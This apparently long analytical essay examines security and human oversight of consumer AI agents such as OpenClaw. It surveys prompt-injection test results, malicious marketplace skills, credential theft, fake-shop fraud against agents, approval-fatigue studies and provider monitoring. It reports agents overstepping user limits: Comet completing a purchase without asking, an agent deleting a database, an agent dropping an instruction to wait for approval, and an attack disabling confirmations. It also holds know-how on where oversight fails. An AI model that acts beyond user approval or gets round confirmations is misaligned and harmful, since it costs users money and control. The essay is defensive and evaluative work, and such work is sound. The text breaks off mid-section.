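There is good evidence of attempted attacks. For *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a real system, and the first probes arrived within minutes. The more sophisticated attackers ignored the AI model and directly targeted the control interface. On 31 March, CyberDesserts counted 9,993 addresses scanning OpenClaw's usual port, 3,282 of them classified as malicious. Some may have been looking for other software that uses the same port.

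DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* describes criminals using hijacked OpenClaw servers to copy websites on a large scale and steal personal data. By contrast, all four cases in an early investigation by MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, were demonstrations or discoveries by researchers. In early February, tens of thousands of instances were exposed and perhaps 15,000 were vulnerable, but the number that criminals took over is unknown.

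### Does prompt injection work outside the laboratory?

An agent is most at risk from prompt injection when it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. A florist's agent that answers customers' emails does all three. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) credits Simon Willison with naming this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Self-hosted agents have done poorly in security tests. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), 113 of 205 attacks (55.1%) on QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, succeeded. The success rate was 85.7% for collecting credentials and 80% for getting data out, but only 35.7% for evading detection. The overall rate covers 13 categories of attack, not just prompt injection.

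Hosted agents have probably become much harder to fool. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. By November, it put the rate for a newer model at about 1%. But in the invented example, a criminal who can target a million agents breaks even if 0.004% of attacks succeed.

Criminals have so far had easier options than prompt injection. In February, MITRE classed prompt injection against OpenClaw as "demonstrated" and reserved "realized" for methods used in the real world, such as compromised skills. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts the weaknesses that users and developers reported in OpenClaw. Access-control failures made up 35.3%, while injection of all kinds, including older forms that don't involve a language model, made up 16.7%. These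 figures count reported weaknesses rather than attacks, and the victim of a successful prompt injection may not notice it.

If developers close the open control pages, prompt injection will become more attractive to attackers by comparison. Expertise helps users only a little in spotting it, because the injected text may be invisible and the agent may read it while the user is asleep. It helps more in limiting the damage, since an expert might let one agent read strangers' emails and give a different one access to the bank account.

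### Malicious skills and stolen keys

Malicious skills are the best-documented attack on people who use agents. Within days of OpenClaw's rise, criminals had uploaded 14 fake skills to its marketplace, ClawHub, most of them disguised as cryptocurrency tools (Fortune, 2026). In June, Fadilpašić (2026) described more, including two that stole information from Macs. By November, over 575 malicious skills had delivered malware to Windows and Mac computers (Pogorelec, 2026).

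ClawHub held more than 56,000 skills around July, so 575 malicious skills would be about 1% of them. This comparison is rough because the marketplace kept changing and the number of malicious skills found depends on how hard people look. It also doesn't measure how many people installed one.

Popularity is a poor guide to safety, so a non-expert who sensibly picks the most popular skill could end up with an unsafe one. Cisco's researchers tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and found that it secretly sent data to an outside server. *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that someone had pushed the skill to the top of the public listings. In one of MITRE's cases, researchers exploited a weakness in the marketplace to make a poisoned skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.

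People who can read code have an advantage if they use that skill, but some criminals plan for inspection. *OpenClaw AI assistant surge sparks major security fears* (Knowles, 2026) describes a copy of OpenClaw's code that was posted under an impostor's name and at first contained no malware. A careful programmer could have checked the copy, approved it and added account keys, which a later update could then have stolen.

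Other malware doesn't need to fool the agent. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports on fake connectors between agents and cryptocurrency exchanges. They start stealing before the agent first uses them, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection wouldn't prevent the theft. Cursor is a programmer's tool, which suggests that technical users fall for this too.

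The agent may also choose which add-on to install. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes agent software that searches ClawHub when it cannot tell which skill a request refers to, then takes the top result. Agents built on the same models tend to make the same mistakes, so many of them could install the same malicious skill. Being able to read code helps the user only if the agent shows the skill before installing it.

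Agents use passwords and access keys to get into a person's accounts, and criminals can steal these credentials. Hudson Rock, a security company, found that ordinary data-stealing malware had taken a victim's OpenClaw files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware was probably a version of Vidar, which has been available off the shelf since 2018, and that nobody had adapted it for OpenClaw. It copied files indiscriminately and happened to pick up the agent's. Taking an agent's files this way adds almost nothing to a criminal's costs but can make each victim much more valuable.

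A badly configured database at Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed the details of more than 32,000 agents, including access keys and private messages. Expert and non-expert owners lost the same things, because knowing how to manage an agent's keys doesn't prevent a service from leaking them. That knowledge does help after a theft, when the owner has to find and replace the keys.

### Deceiving the agent instead of the person

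Criminals can also deceive an agent without giving it hidden instructions. A fake shop can offer a real brand at a good price, or an invoice can list the wrong bank account. The agent follows its user's request but relies on a false claim.

In August 2025, the security company Guardio asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop it had built. In some runs the agent filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking the user. In others it refused or handed control back. One product's behaviour over a year ago is weak evidence about current agents, and public counts of real losses from this kind of fraud are hard to find.

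Fraud can scale better against agents than against people, because a criminal running a fake shop doesn't need to rush or charm an agent. If a page convinces one agent, the criminal can show it to every similar agent. This repetition can also help the agents' provider detect the fraud, since thousands of purchases from a week-old shop would stand out in its records.

Knowing the trade helps more here than technical expertise. A florist may notice that the price for roses is lower than any wholesaler charges, but only if the agent shows the florist the order before paying.

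### What can an unskilled attacker do with an agent?

Agents also spread to people who want to harm others. The clearest sign is that crimes with small rewards now seem worth attempting. *Game devs are being extorted with AI game-cloning threats* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes emails to small game developers from people threatening to copy their unreleased games with AI and publish them first. The senders demanded hundreds to thousands of dollars. Cloning a game by hand to extort $500 would make little sense, but a threat takes little effort if AI can do most of the work, and even less if it is a bluff.

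In a more direct example, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that someone who seemed unable to write the difficult parts of ransomware (malware that locks files so the attacker can demand payment) had used Claude to build it. This person charged other criminals $400 to $1,200 for a copy.

Other cases show one person or group doing more with AI, but they may have been experienced criminals already. The DFIR Report (2026) examined an operation called Bissa, which used AI to help break into many systems and collect credentials. Its alerts went to a private chat with one human member. In December, *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported the theft of more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from organisations including Harvard and SoftBank.

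*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, warns against exaggerating the change. It points out that self-spreading malware infected millions of computers that year without AI, and that the defences against it still work. This is a good argument that fast attacks are not new, but a weaker one against the claim that more people can now launch them, because writing those earlier worms took skill.

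The models can do more than most of these cases required. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. How much of that ability an unskilled person can use depends on who gets access and what the model refuses to do. A useful test would have beginners try to break into a harmless practice network, half with a current consumer agent and half without.

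### From a florist's inbox to a hotel's bank account

Attackers have long broken into large firms through smaller ones. In 2013, criminals who stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target got in with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. An agent can make such a contractor more useful to attackers by putting the firm's email, files and customer accounts behind one login.

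Suppose a criminal who takes over a florist's agent can steal $300 from the florist. The florist also supplies a hotel that pays invoices of $12,000. The criminal could reply to an existing conversation from the florist's real address and ask the hotel to pay into a new bank account. If that works one time in twenty, it adds an average of $600, raising the value of the attack from $300 to $900. Even an excellent security team at the hotel might miss the fraud, because the message comes from a supplier the hotel knows.

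SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* advises companies to watch for suppliers whose staff are experimenting with autonomous agents. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* warns that employees try a personal agent in their spare time and then connect it to their employer's systems.

It is hard to tell how common this is. Constantinescu writes that many exposed instances seemed to come from corporate addresses, but *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 98.6% of its instances on cloud or hosting services. An address at a hosting company doesn't show whether the customer is a bank, a plumber or a student. No well-known case yet exists of criminals reaching a large company through a small supplier's agent, but the precedents make one likely as more small firms adopt agents, particularly for messages and payments.

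### Are hosted agents safer than what experts run?

If non-experts mostly use hosted agents, they could be safer than earlier enthusiasts. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's former ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent usually asked before consequential actions and blocked bank transfers, while OpenClaw could run without asking for approval.

A provider can also repair everyone's agent at once. OpenClaw has no central way to update or stop instances, according to Claw Times. Its developers fixed three serious flaws on 29 January, but 78% of the control panels in SecurityScorecard's February data still carried one of the project's older names, which suggests that their owners hadn't installed the fix. Someone who installed OpenClaw in January by following an influencer's video may not know an update exists.

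The objection is that a provider holding millions of people's accounts is a far more valuable target than any single user. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole users' prompts from three companies that run AI models for others, and went undetected for months. The largest companies have weaknesses too. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) reports that a start-up used Claude to help it get into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository, then told OpenAI about the flaws.

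Both arguments can be right, because one is mainly about the average year and the other about the worst. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million people run their own agents and each has a 2% chance of a break-in during a year. That makes about 20,000 victims every year. Suppose a hosted service lowers the individual risk to 0.1% but adds a 1-in-200 chance each year that a breach of the provider affects everyone. The expected number of victims falls to about 6,000 a year, but about one year in 200 would have a million. If the other figures stay the same, hosting has fewer expected victims as long as the yearly chance of a total breach is below about 1.9%.

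For non-experts, the hosted agent is very probably the safer choice. The exposed OpenClaw instances show how easily self-hosting goes wrong, and no breach of a large consumer agent provider on the scale of the example has become public. The choice is closer for experts who can secure a machine properly. They might cut the 2% risk of self-hosting to well under the hosted service's 0.6% average, and they would avoid a provider breach that affects a million users at once.

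## Can non-experts supervise their own agents?

The user of a hosted agent doesn't have to secure a server, but somebody still has to check what the agent does. That takes four steps: noticing that something needs attention, understanding it, judging whether it is acceptable, and stopping or undoing it. The table applies these steps to the two-year contract that the internet provider offered the retired teacher.

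| Step | What the user has to know | In the internet bill example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What the agent normally does and where its actions appear | The lower price comes with a contract |
| Understand | What the action will change, and for how long | The contract lasts two years, and leaving early costs money |
| Judge | The user's own plans, budget and preferences | The teacher may move in the spring |
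| Stop or undo | Where the stop control is, and how long the action stays reversible | The teacher can refuse the offer, or cancel if the provider allows it |

Only the teacher can judge, and judging takes no technical knowledge. The rest of supervision depends heavily on what the product shows. An approval prompt interrupts the user, so they don't have to notice the action on their own, but a vague prompt leaves them to guess what the action does. A prompt also covers only one moment. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and describe three ways to oversee them: steering, monitoring in real time and auditing afterwards.

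### Warnings people stopped reading

People have long approved software prompts without paying much attention to them. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of phone users paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialog shown to about 80,000 users of a privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept it the more it looked like a standard licence agreement, apparently because years of such agreements had taught them to click accept.

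But people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. The two groups of users may have differed, but Firefox's design also made it harder to continue.

### How often do people catch an agent's bad action?

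Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on approving an agent's actions, in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent that the company sells. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner.

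An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most prompts with the check. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The 13.6% figure reflects how people click through prompts on a paid job, and careful people can surely do better. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

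Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show how well they supervise, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan may be easier to compare with what the user wanted because it describes the whole job before the work starts. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a different approach, unrelated to safety.

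People also miss mistakes in finished work. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills received some correct code, some that visibly failed its checks and some with a defect that the checks didn't catch. They readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

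A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

#### Does a better prompt help?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. In one scenario, the user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

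| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a plain statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

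Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from a log to a stated consequence, may be due to chance, since each version had only 20 participants. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fuller versions.

A better prompt therefore seems to improve understanding, but it takes about twice as long to read and needs an accurate record of what the agent has done. In a separate test, the monitor that would supply these statements detected 89% of violations, so users would get no useful warning about the other 11%.

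### When non-experts write the rules

The best evidence on non-experts comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

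One group of 34 people approved or refused every action, which took them 142 seconds in total. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the required ones. 27 of them refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but only 4 refused a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The call was arguably helpful, and excluding it, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

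A second group of 44 users had an automatic reviewer that let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so prompting them at the right moment doesn't guarantee a good decision.

The last 35 people set standing rules. For spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, even though standing rules seem to give people the most control. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. In 56 of these cases, the person had said beforehand that the assistant should never take the action, but in 24 of the 56 they approved it anyway.

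It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved more, but setting rules may have made them feel already protected. Some of the rule-writers joined after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

| Study | Who checked | How common bad actions were | Share caught |
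|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 Python users | A third of tasks had a silent defect | 39% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 76% |

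People generally caught a larger share of bad actions in tasks where those actions were more common. This is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in many other ways, but it is a reason to expect lower catch rates at home. Someone whose agent makes one mistake in 200 actions will see many harmless prompts for each one that matters. Real money might make people more careful than they were in a simulation, but probably not for months.

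### Do experienced users supervise less, or better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work.

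Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because someone who has seen hundreds of routine file edits can save their attention for unusual ones, and may supervise better while approving fewer steps.

The data don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, because an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught one. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A new user who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have had good results early on. A better test would plant harmless errors in the agents' work and compare how many new and experienced users caught.

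Some people turn approvals off because they are tired of them. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports of damaged or leaked files, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the writer describes often not understanding what Claude Code wanted to do, getting annoyed, and giving it blanket permission for many common commands. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also adjusted how closely they monitored agents based on risk, time and fatigue.

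How developers supervise agents is an imperfect guide to how consumers will. Developers can test code before using it and can usually restore an earlier version, but consumers can't test an email to a landlord before it is sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, but the estimate relied on an AI model's ratings, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The share is probably higher for agents that make bookings, buy things and write to people.

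Like developers, consumers will probably come to approve fewer agent actions individually, because anyone can get tired of prompts. But they are less likely than developers to become good at stepping in, because they may not know what a normal sequence of steps looks like.

### Controls that ask less of the user

A provider can ask for the user's approval only when an action spends money or can't be undone. ChatGPT Wallet works this way for purchases. Global News reports that Visa, which is building the payment system with OpenAI, said customers would have to approve each transaction during the test stage. This should work well when the approval prompt shows the shop, the item and the total price, since most people can tell whether they want to spend $80 on a toaster.

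Spending limits need even less attention. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), Visa and OpenAI planned to let users cap spending and restrict which merchants an agent can pay. A $50 weekly cap limits losses to $50 a week, even if the user is tired or too trusting. It doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing for $31, and a household that needs a $400 plane ticket has to raise the cap just when a mistake would be expensive.

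Undo is useful because people often recognise a mistake only when they see the result. For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel, then a chance to undo. Someone who misses the countdown can still recover a deleted file if the agent hasn't emptied the recycle bin. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people rated how agents responded after doing harm, such as sending a spam email. An apology may help, but the recipients have already read the message.

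A refund is a way to undo a payment. Visa says it will handle disputes over agents' purchases under its usual rules, which include checking whether the consumer intended the purchase. Intent is easy to judge if a thief used the card, but harder if the cardholder asked an agent to "sort out dinner for Saturday" and it booked a non-refundable table for twelve.

Activity summaries, such as the new view in dots, let people check an agent's work at a convenient time. Live monitoring can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator on websites with manipulative designs. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulative designs but narrowed their attention and took mental effort. Hossain and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a clearer display of an agent's steps helped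 people find errors faster but increased their false confidence.

A summary of what an agent did should come from the service's own records, because one written by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent had made about its actions. Users still have to read the summary for it to help them.

A trusted relative or adviser could act as a second approver for the largest actions. If the teacher and a daughter each caught 60% of bad requests independently, together they would catch 84%. The real figure would be lower, because both would see the same prompt and each might check less carefully, assuming the other was checking. The daughter would also learn about the teacher's finances, which is a risk because some relatives steal. A second approver makes most sense for rare, large payments that can wait a day. Tests of this approach with agents are hard to find.

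The companies' descriptions of their products are also different from evidence that the controls work.

| Product | What the company describes | What a test would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Users define what a dot may do on its own, review results and stop tasks (OpenAI, Ortiz) | How many planted mistakes ordinary users stop in time |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Users approve purchases (Ortiz) | How many unwanted purchases people refuse after months of routine ones |
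| Muse | The agent and the user's data stay on a dedicated virtual machine (Ortutay) | Whether users know what Muse has agreed to while negotiating for them |

No company seems to have published such a test for any of the three. Muse's virtual machine may well limit the damage from an attack, but it doesn't help anyone judge a two-year contract.

### Two hundred actions a week

Consider an invented example in which a household agent takes 200 actions a week, five of them consequential, meaning they spend money or can't be undone. Over ten weeks, it takes 2,000 actions, 50 of them consequential, and makes 20 mistakes. Five of the mistakes are consequential actions and cost $100 each. The other 15 cost $5 each, mostly in time spent fixing them.

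Experiments can provide estimates of the user's time and accuracy. People in Yan's study took about eight seconds per approval and blocked 60% of unrequested actions. Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands. When the consequence was stated, volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took 33 seconds and caught 76%.

| Rule | Share of mistakes caught | User's time over ten weeks | $100 mistakes caught | $5 mistakes caught | Loss avoided |
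|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 2,000 | 60% | 4 hours 23 minutes | 3 | 9 | $345 |
| Ask about all 2,000 | 14% | 4 hours 23 minutes | 0.7 | 2.1 | $81 |
| Ask about the 50 | 60% | 7 minutes | 3 | 0 | $300 |
| Ask about the 50, with consequences stated | 76% | 28 minutes | 3.8 | 0 | $380 |

Even if the user stays equally alert, an agent that asks about everything saves only $45 more than one that asks about the 50, and answering it takes more than four extra hours, so the user saves less than $11 per extra hour. To avoid the same $300 loss, the user would have to catch 52% of the mistakes across all 2,000 prompts. The 14% figure comes from programmers' work and may not apply at home, but probably no one would read the 1,900th prompt as carefully as the first.

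The shorter list is also more worth reading, because one in ten of its prompts concerns a mistake, compared with one in a hundred on the full list.

Asking the user about only a few actions works only if the software identifies those actions correctly. Yan also built a program to sort agents' tools by their consequences. In a simulation of a rule forbidding one kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that could take such actions. If the household's agent similarly failed to flag 14% of the five consequential mistakes, a user who catches 60% of those flagged would stop about 2.6 of the five.

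The user can fix many of the $5 mistakes afterwards. If the user spends five minutes a week reading a summary and reverses 5 of the 15 mistakes at no further cost, that saves $25 for 50 minutes' work. That is a better use of time than approving every action, though some people will reasonably decide to live with a few misfiled emails.

### Which kinds of control are real?

Non-experts can supervise an agent most reliably by setting limits before it starts. They can choose which accounts to connect, cap its spending and forbid it to post in public. These decisions depend on knowing their own lives. The limits work while the user is asleep only if the software enforces them. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval was just text in a conversation, and the agent lost it.

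People are also fairly good at recognising a visible failure, and at judging an occasional request that states the amount, the recipient and the consequence. They still miss perhaps a quarter to a half of the bad requests, so a consequential action needs a limit or the option of a refund as well.

Approving a long stream of prompts, requiring an agent to ask about everything, or having a stop button for a task that finishes before the user checks on it mostly gives the appearance of control. Non-experts also can't be expected to find a hidden instruction in a web page or a silent error in a long activity log. Asking them to supervise this way can leave them worse off, because someone who has approved a vague request may find it harder to get their money back.

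## What can providers, platforms and governments oversee instead?

A user who can't follow an activity log may not need to if someone else is monitoring the agent. The provider of a hosted agent has a record of every task, a bank of every payment, and a website of every click on its pages. These records don't show that the retired teacher may move in the spring, so the companies that hold them can't replace the user's judgment, but they can limit the damage when the user misses something. Some of their measures get harder to run as agents spread, and many don't cover self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw.

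### What would 830 reviewers find?

A provider can have software check every task and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose it has 35 million users, OpenAI's count from September, and each runs five tasks a week. If the software flags 0.1% of those 175 million tasks and each flag takes ten minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 29,000 hours a week on 175,000 flags. The provider would need about 830 reviewers if each worked 35 hours a week.

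A large company could afford that. If each reviewer costs $60,000 a year, the total is about $50 million a year, or $1.43 per user, compared with $240 for a Plus subscription. But the bill grows with tasks as well as users. If people hand over ongoing responsibilities and the average rises to 50 tasks a week, the same rule would require 8,300 reviewers.

The bigger problem is the review work itself, because nearly all the flags would be false alarms. Suppose one task in 100,000 does serious harm and the software flags 90% of those. Only 1,575 of the 175,000 flags would then be real, and a reviewer who reads 210 cases a week would find about two. People stop reading carefully when real cases are that rare, whether or not they are paid.

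Reviewers are also slow. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so a reviewer who opened the case an hour later could only have helped with the recovery. A provider could hold each flagged action until someone reviews it, but this would delay more than 173,000 harmless tasks every week.

Automatic monitoring is much better at finding one fault that affects many accounts. If a fault ruins one task in 10,000, nobody who runs five tasks a week will see a pattern, but the provider's records would contain 17,500 similar failures in a week, and an engineer would need to read only a few. This monitoring gets more accurate and cheaper per user as the agent spreads.

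#### The privacy cost

A user who runs five tasks a week, with 0.1% of tasks flagged, has a 23% chance that a stranger will read at least one of them during a year. At 50 tasks a week, the chance is 93%. If the flags fall mostly on the same people, fewer users are affected, but those people lose more privacy. More than 99% of the flagged tasks in the example are harmless, and they might include a medical appointment or an email from a friend who never agreed to monitoring.

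A provider can reduce the intrusion by using software to do the reading, as OpenAI did for its study of Codex. It can also show reviewers only the flagged action and hide the rest of the inbox. But a harmful action can look innocent on its own. For example, sending a file to an approved auditor is fine unless an earlier step put raw invoices in it.

Monitoring by an agent's provider doesn't cover self-hosted agents, but if an agent sends requests to a company's model, that company may see part of its work. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If a self-hosted agent runs an open model on its owner's computer, only the owner can see what it does.

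### Defaults and isolated machines

Restrictive defaults protect people without anyone having to monitor the agent, and they cost almost nothing per user. In October, OpenAI began testing text messaging for dots. In the test, a dot can text only its own user, and nobody else can text the dot. This prevents embarrassing texts to customers and malicious texts from strangers. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, according to Keverenge. A separate address could help recipients tell the agent from its user, but it may also give strangers a new way to send the agent instructions.

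An isolated machine keeps an agent away from the user's other files and programs. Staufer and colleagues found public documentation of such isolation for only 9 of the 30 agents. The cost per user stays roughly flat because every additional user needs some computing space. Isolation also does little to protect the accounts the agent has signed in to, since a hijacked agent can still send email from a perfectly isolated machine.

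*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) proposes a narrower kind of limit. Many parties, including advertisers, contribute to a typical web page, but an agent reads it as a single text or picture. Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one element of the page at a time, such as a link or a button. The software around the model then allows only what that element can do. Clicking a heading outside any link or button does nothing, so the heading's text can't make the agent buy something.

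On 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 73.1% of the attacks got past a conventional planner and 12.8% got past INTACT's. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent, though Iqbal expects that running the checks in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Whether the remaining 12.8% of attacks succeed depends on the user again. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on the prompt. At those rates, about 3% to 7% of all attacks would succeed. INTACT also doesn't protect against dishonest websites, so it wouldn't stop an agent from shopping at a fake Walmart site. It runs on an ordinary browser and its code is public, so developers of self-hosted agents could adopt it too.

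The agent must not be able to change its own limits, wherever they are set. In one of MITRE's cases, a researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker turn off OpenClaw's confirmations and run commands directly on the owner's machine. An approval setting that the agent can edit protects the user only until someone takes control of the agent.

### Forced updates and remote shutdown

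A provider can test an update on a few users before forcing it on every hosted agent. If only 1% of users received an update with the fault described above, it would ruin 175 tasks in its first week instead of 17,500. Those 175 failures should be enough for the provider to notice the fault and withdraw the update. The provider pays for this testing once, however many people benefit.

A remote shutdown is faster than a repair, but stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. The teacher's agent may have cancelled the old internet contract but not yet signed the new one. If half of all florists depended on one provider's agent, a Friday shutdown would leave messages about many weekend weddings unanswered. The provider therefore needs to be able to stop one kind of action, such as payments, and leave the rest running.

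Neither measure is available to OpenClaw's developers. The company that provides the model can refuse requests from a dangerous version of the agent if it can recognise them, but that would also stop the agent's harmless work. Refusing requests would not stop an agent that uses an open model on its owner's computer.

### Can a skill store check 56,000 skills?

Reviewing each of the 56,000 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, once for 30 minutes would take 28,000 hours, or a year's work for 16 people. The total depends on the number of skills, so the review time per user would fall if the number of users grew faster than the number of skills.

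Checking a skill once isn't enough, because a harmless skill can turn malicious in a later version, as the browser extension The Great Suspender did. If every skill changed once a month, ClawHub would need about 190 reviewers. AI is also making such add-ons easier to produce. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that agents reach through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The share of new programs supplying these tools that showed signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Open stores will probably become unable to check skills by hand and have to rely on automatic scans, which criminals can test their malware against.

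A digital signature shows who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it since. It would have exposed the impostor's copy of OpenClaw, at least to users who knew whose signature to expect. It wouldn't have helped with The Great Suspender, because the new owner could publish updates as the legitimate publisher. Signing costs very little, but it doesn't show that the code is safe, so users still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

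Removal has to reach the copies people have already installed. Google could disable a malicious extension inside Chrome, but taking a skill off ClawHub only prevents new downloads unless the agent also checks for withdrawn skills. Even if the agent's owner deletes the skill, a malicious instruction from it could remain in the agent's memory. According to MITRE, OpenClaw's third-party skills ran with all the agent's privileges and could write directly to its long-term memory, which didn't record where an entry came from.

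A store could do more by limiting what each skill can access. A skill that looks up the weather doesn't need to read email, and enforcing that limit doesn't require anyone to judge the author's intentions.

### Operating systems and rented servers

Operating systems can oversee self-hosted agents because those agents have to run on them. Apple's macOS, for example, requires the user's permission before a program can read the Documents folder. An operating system could also keep a log that the agent can't edit. However, someone who wants a capable assistant may grant it access to the whole disk on the first day.

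Most exposed OpenClaw instances run on rented servers, so hosting companies could do more than anyone else to protect them. They could close OpenClaw's usual port unless a customer asks to open it, or email customers whose control pages are public. Security companies already scan for these pages, so this would take little extra work. Some customers would still open the port, but they would have to choose to.

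### How can a website recognise an agent?

A website can apply special rules to agents only if it can tell them from people. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how easy that is in *FP-Agent*. They built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post, then recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students using it. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and the students made 546 in total.

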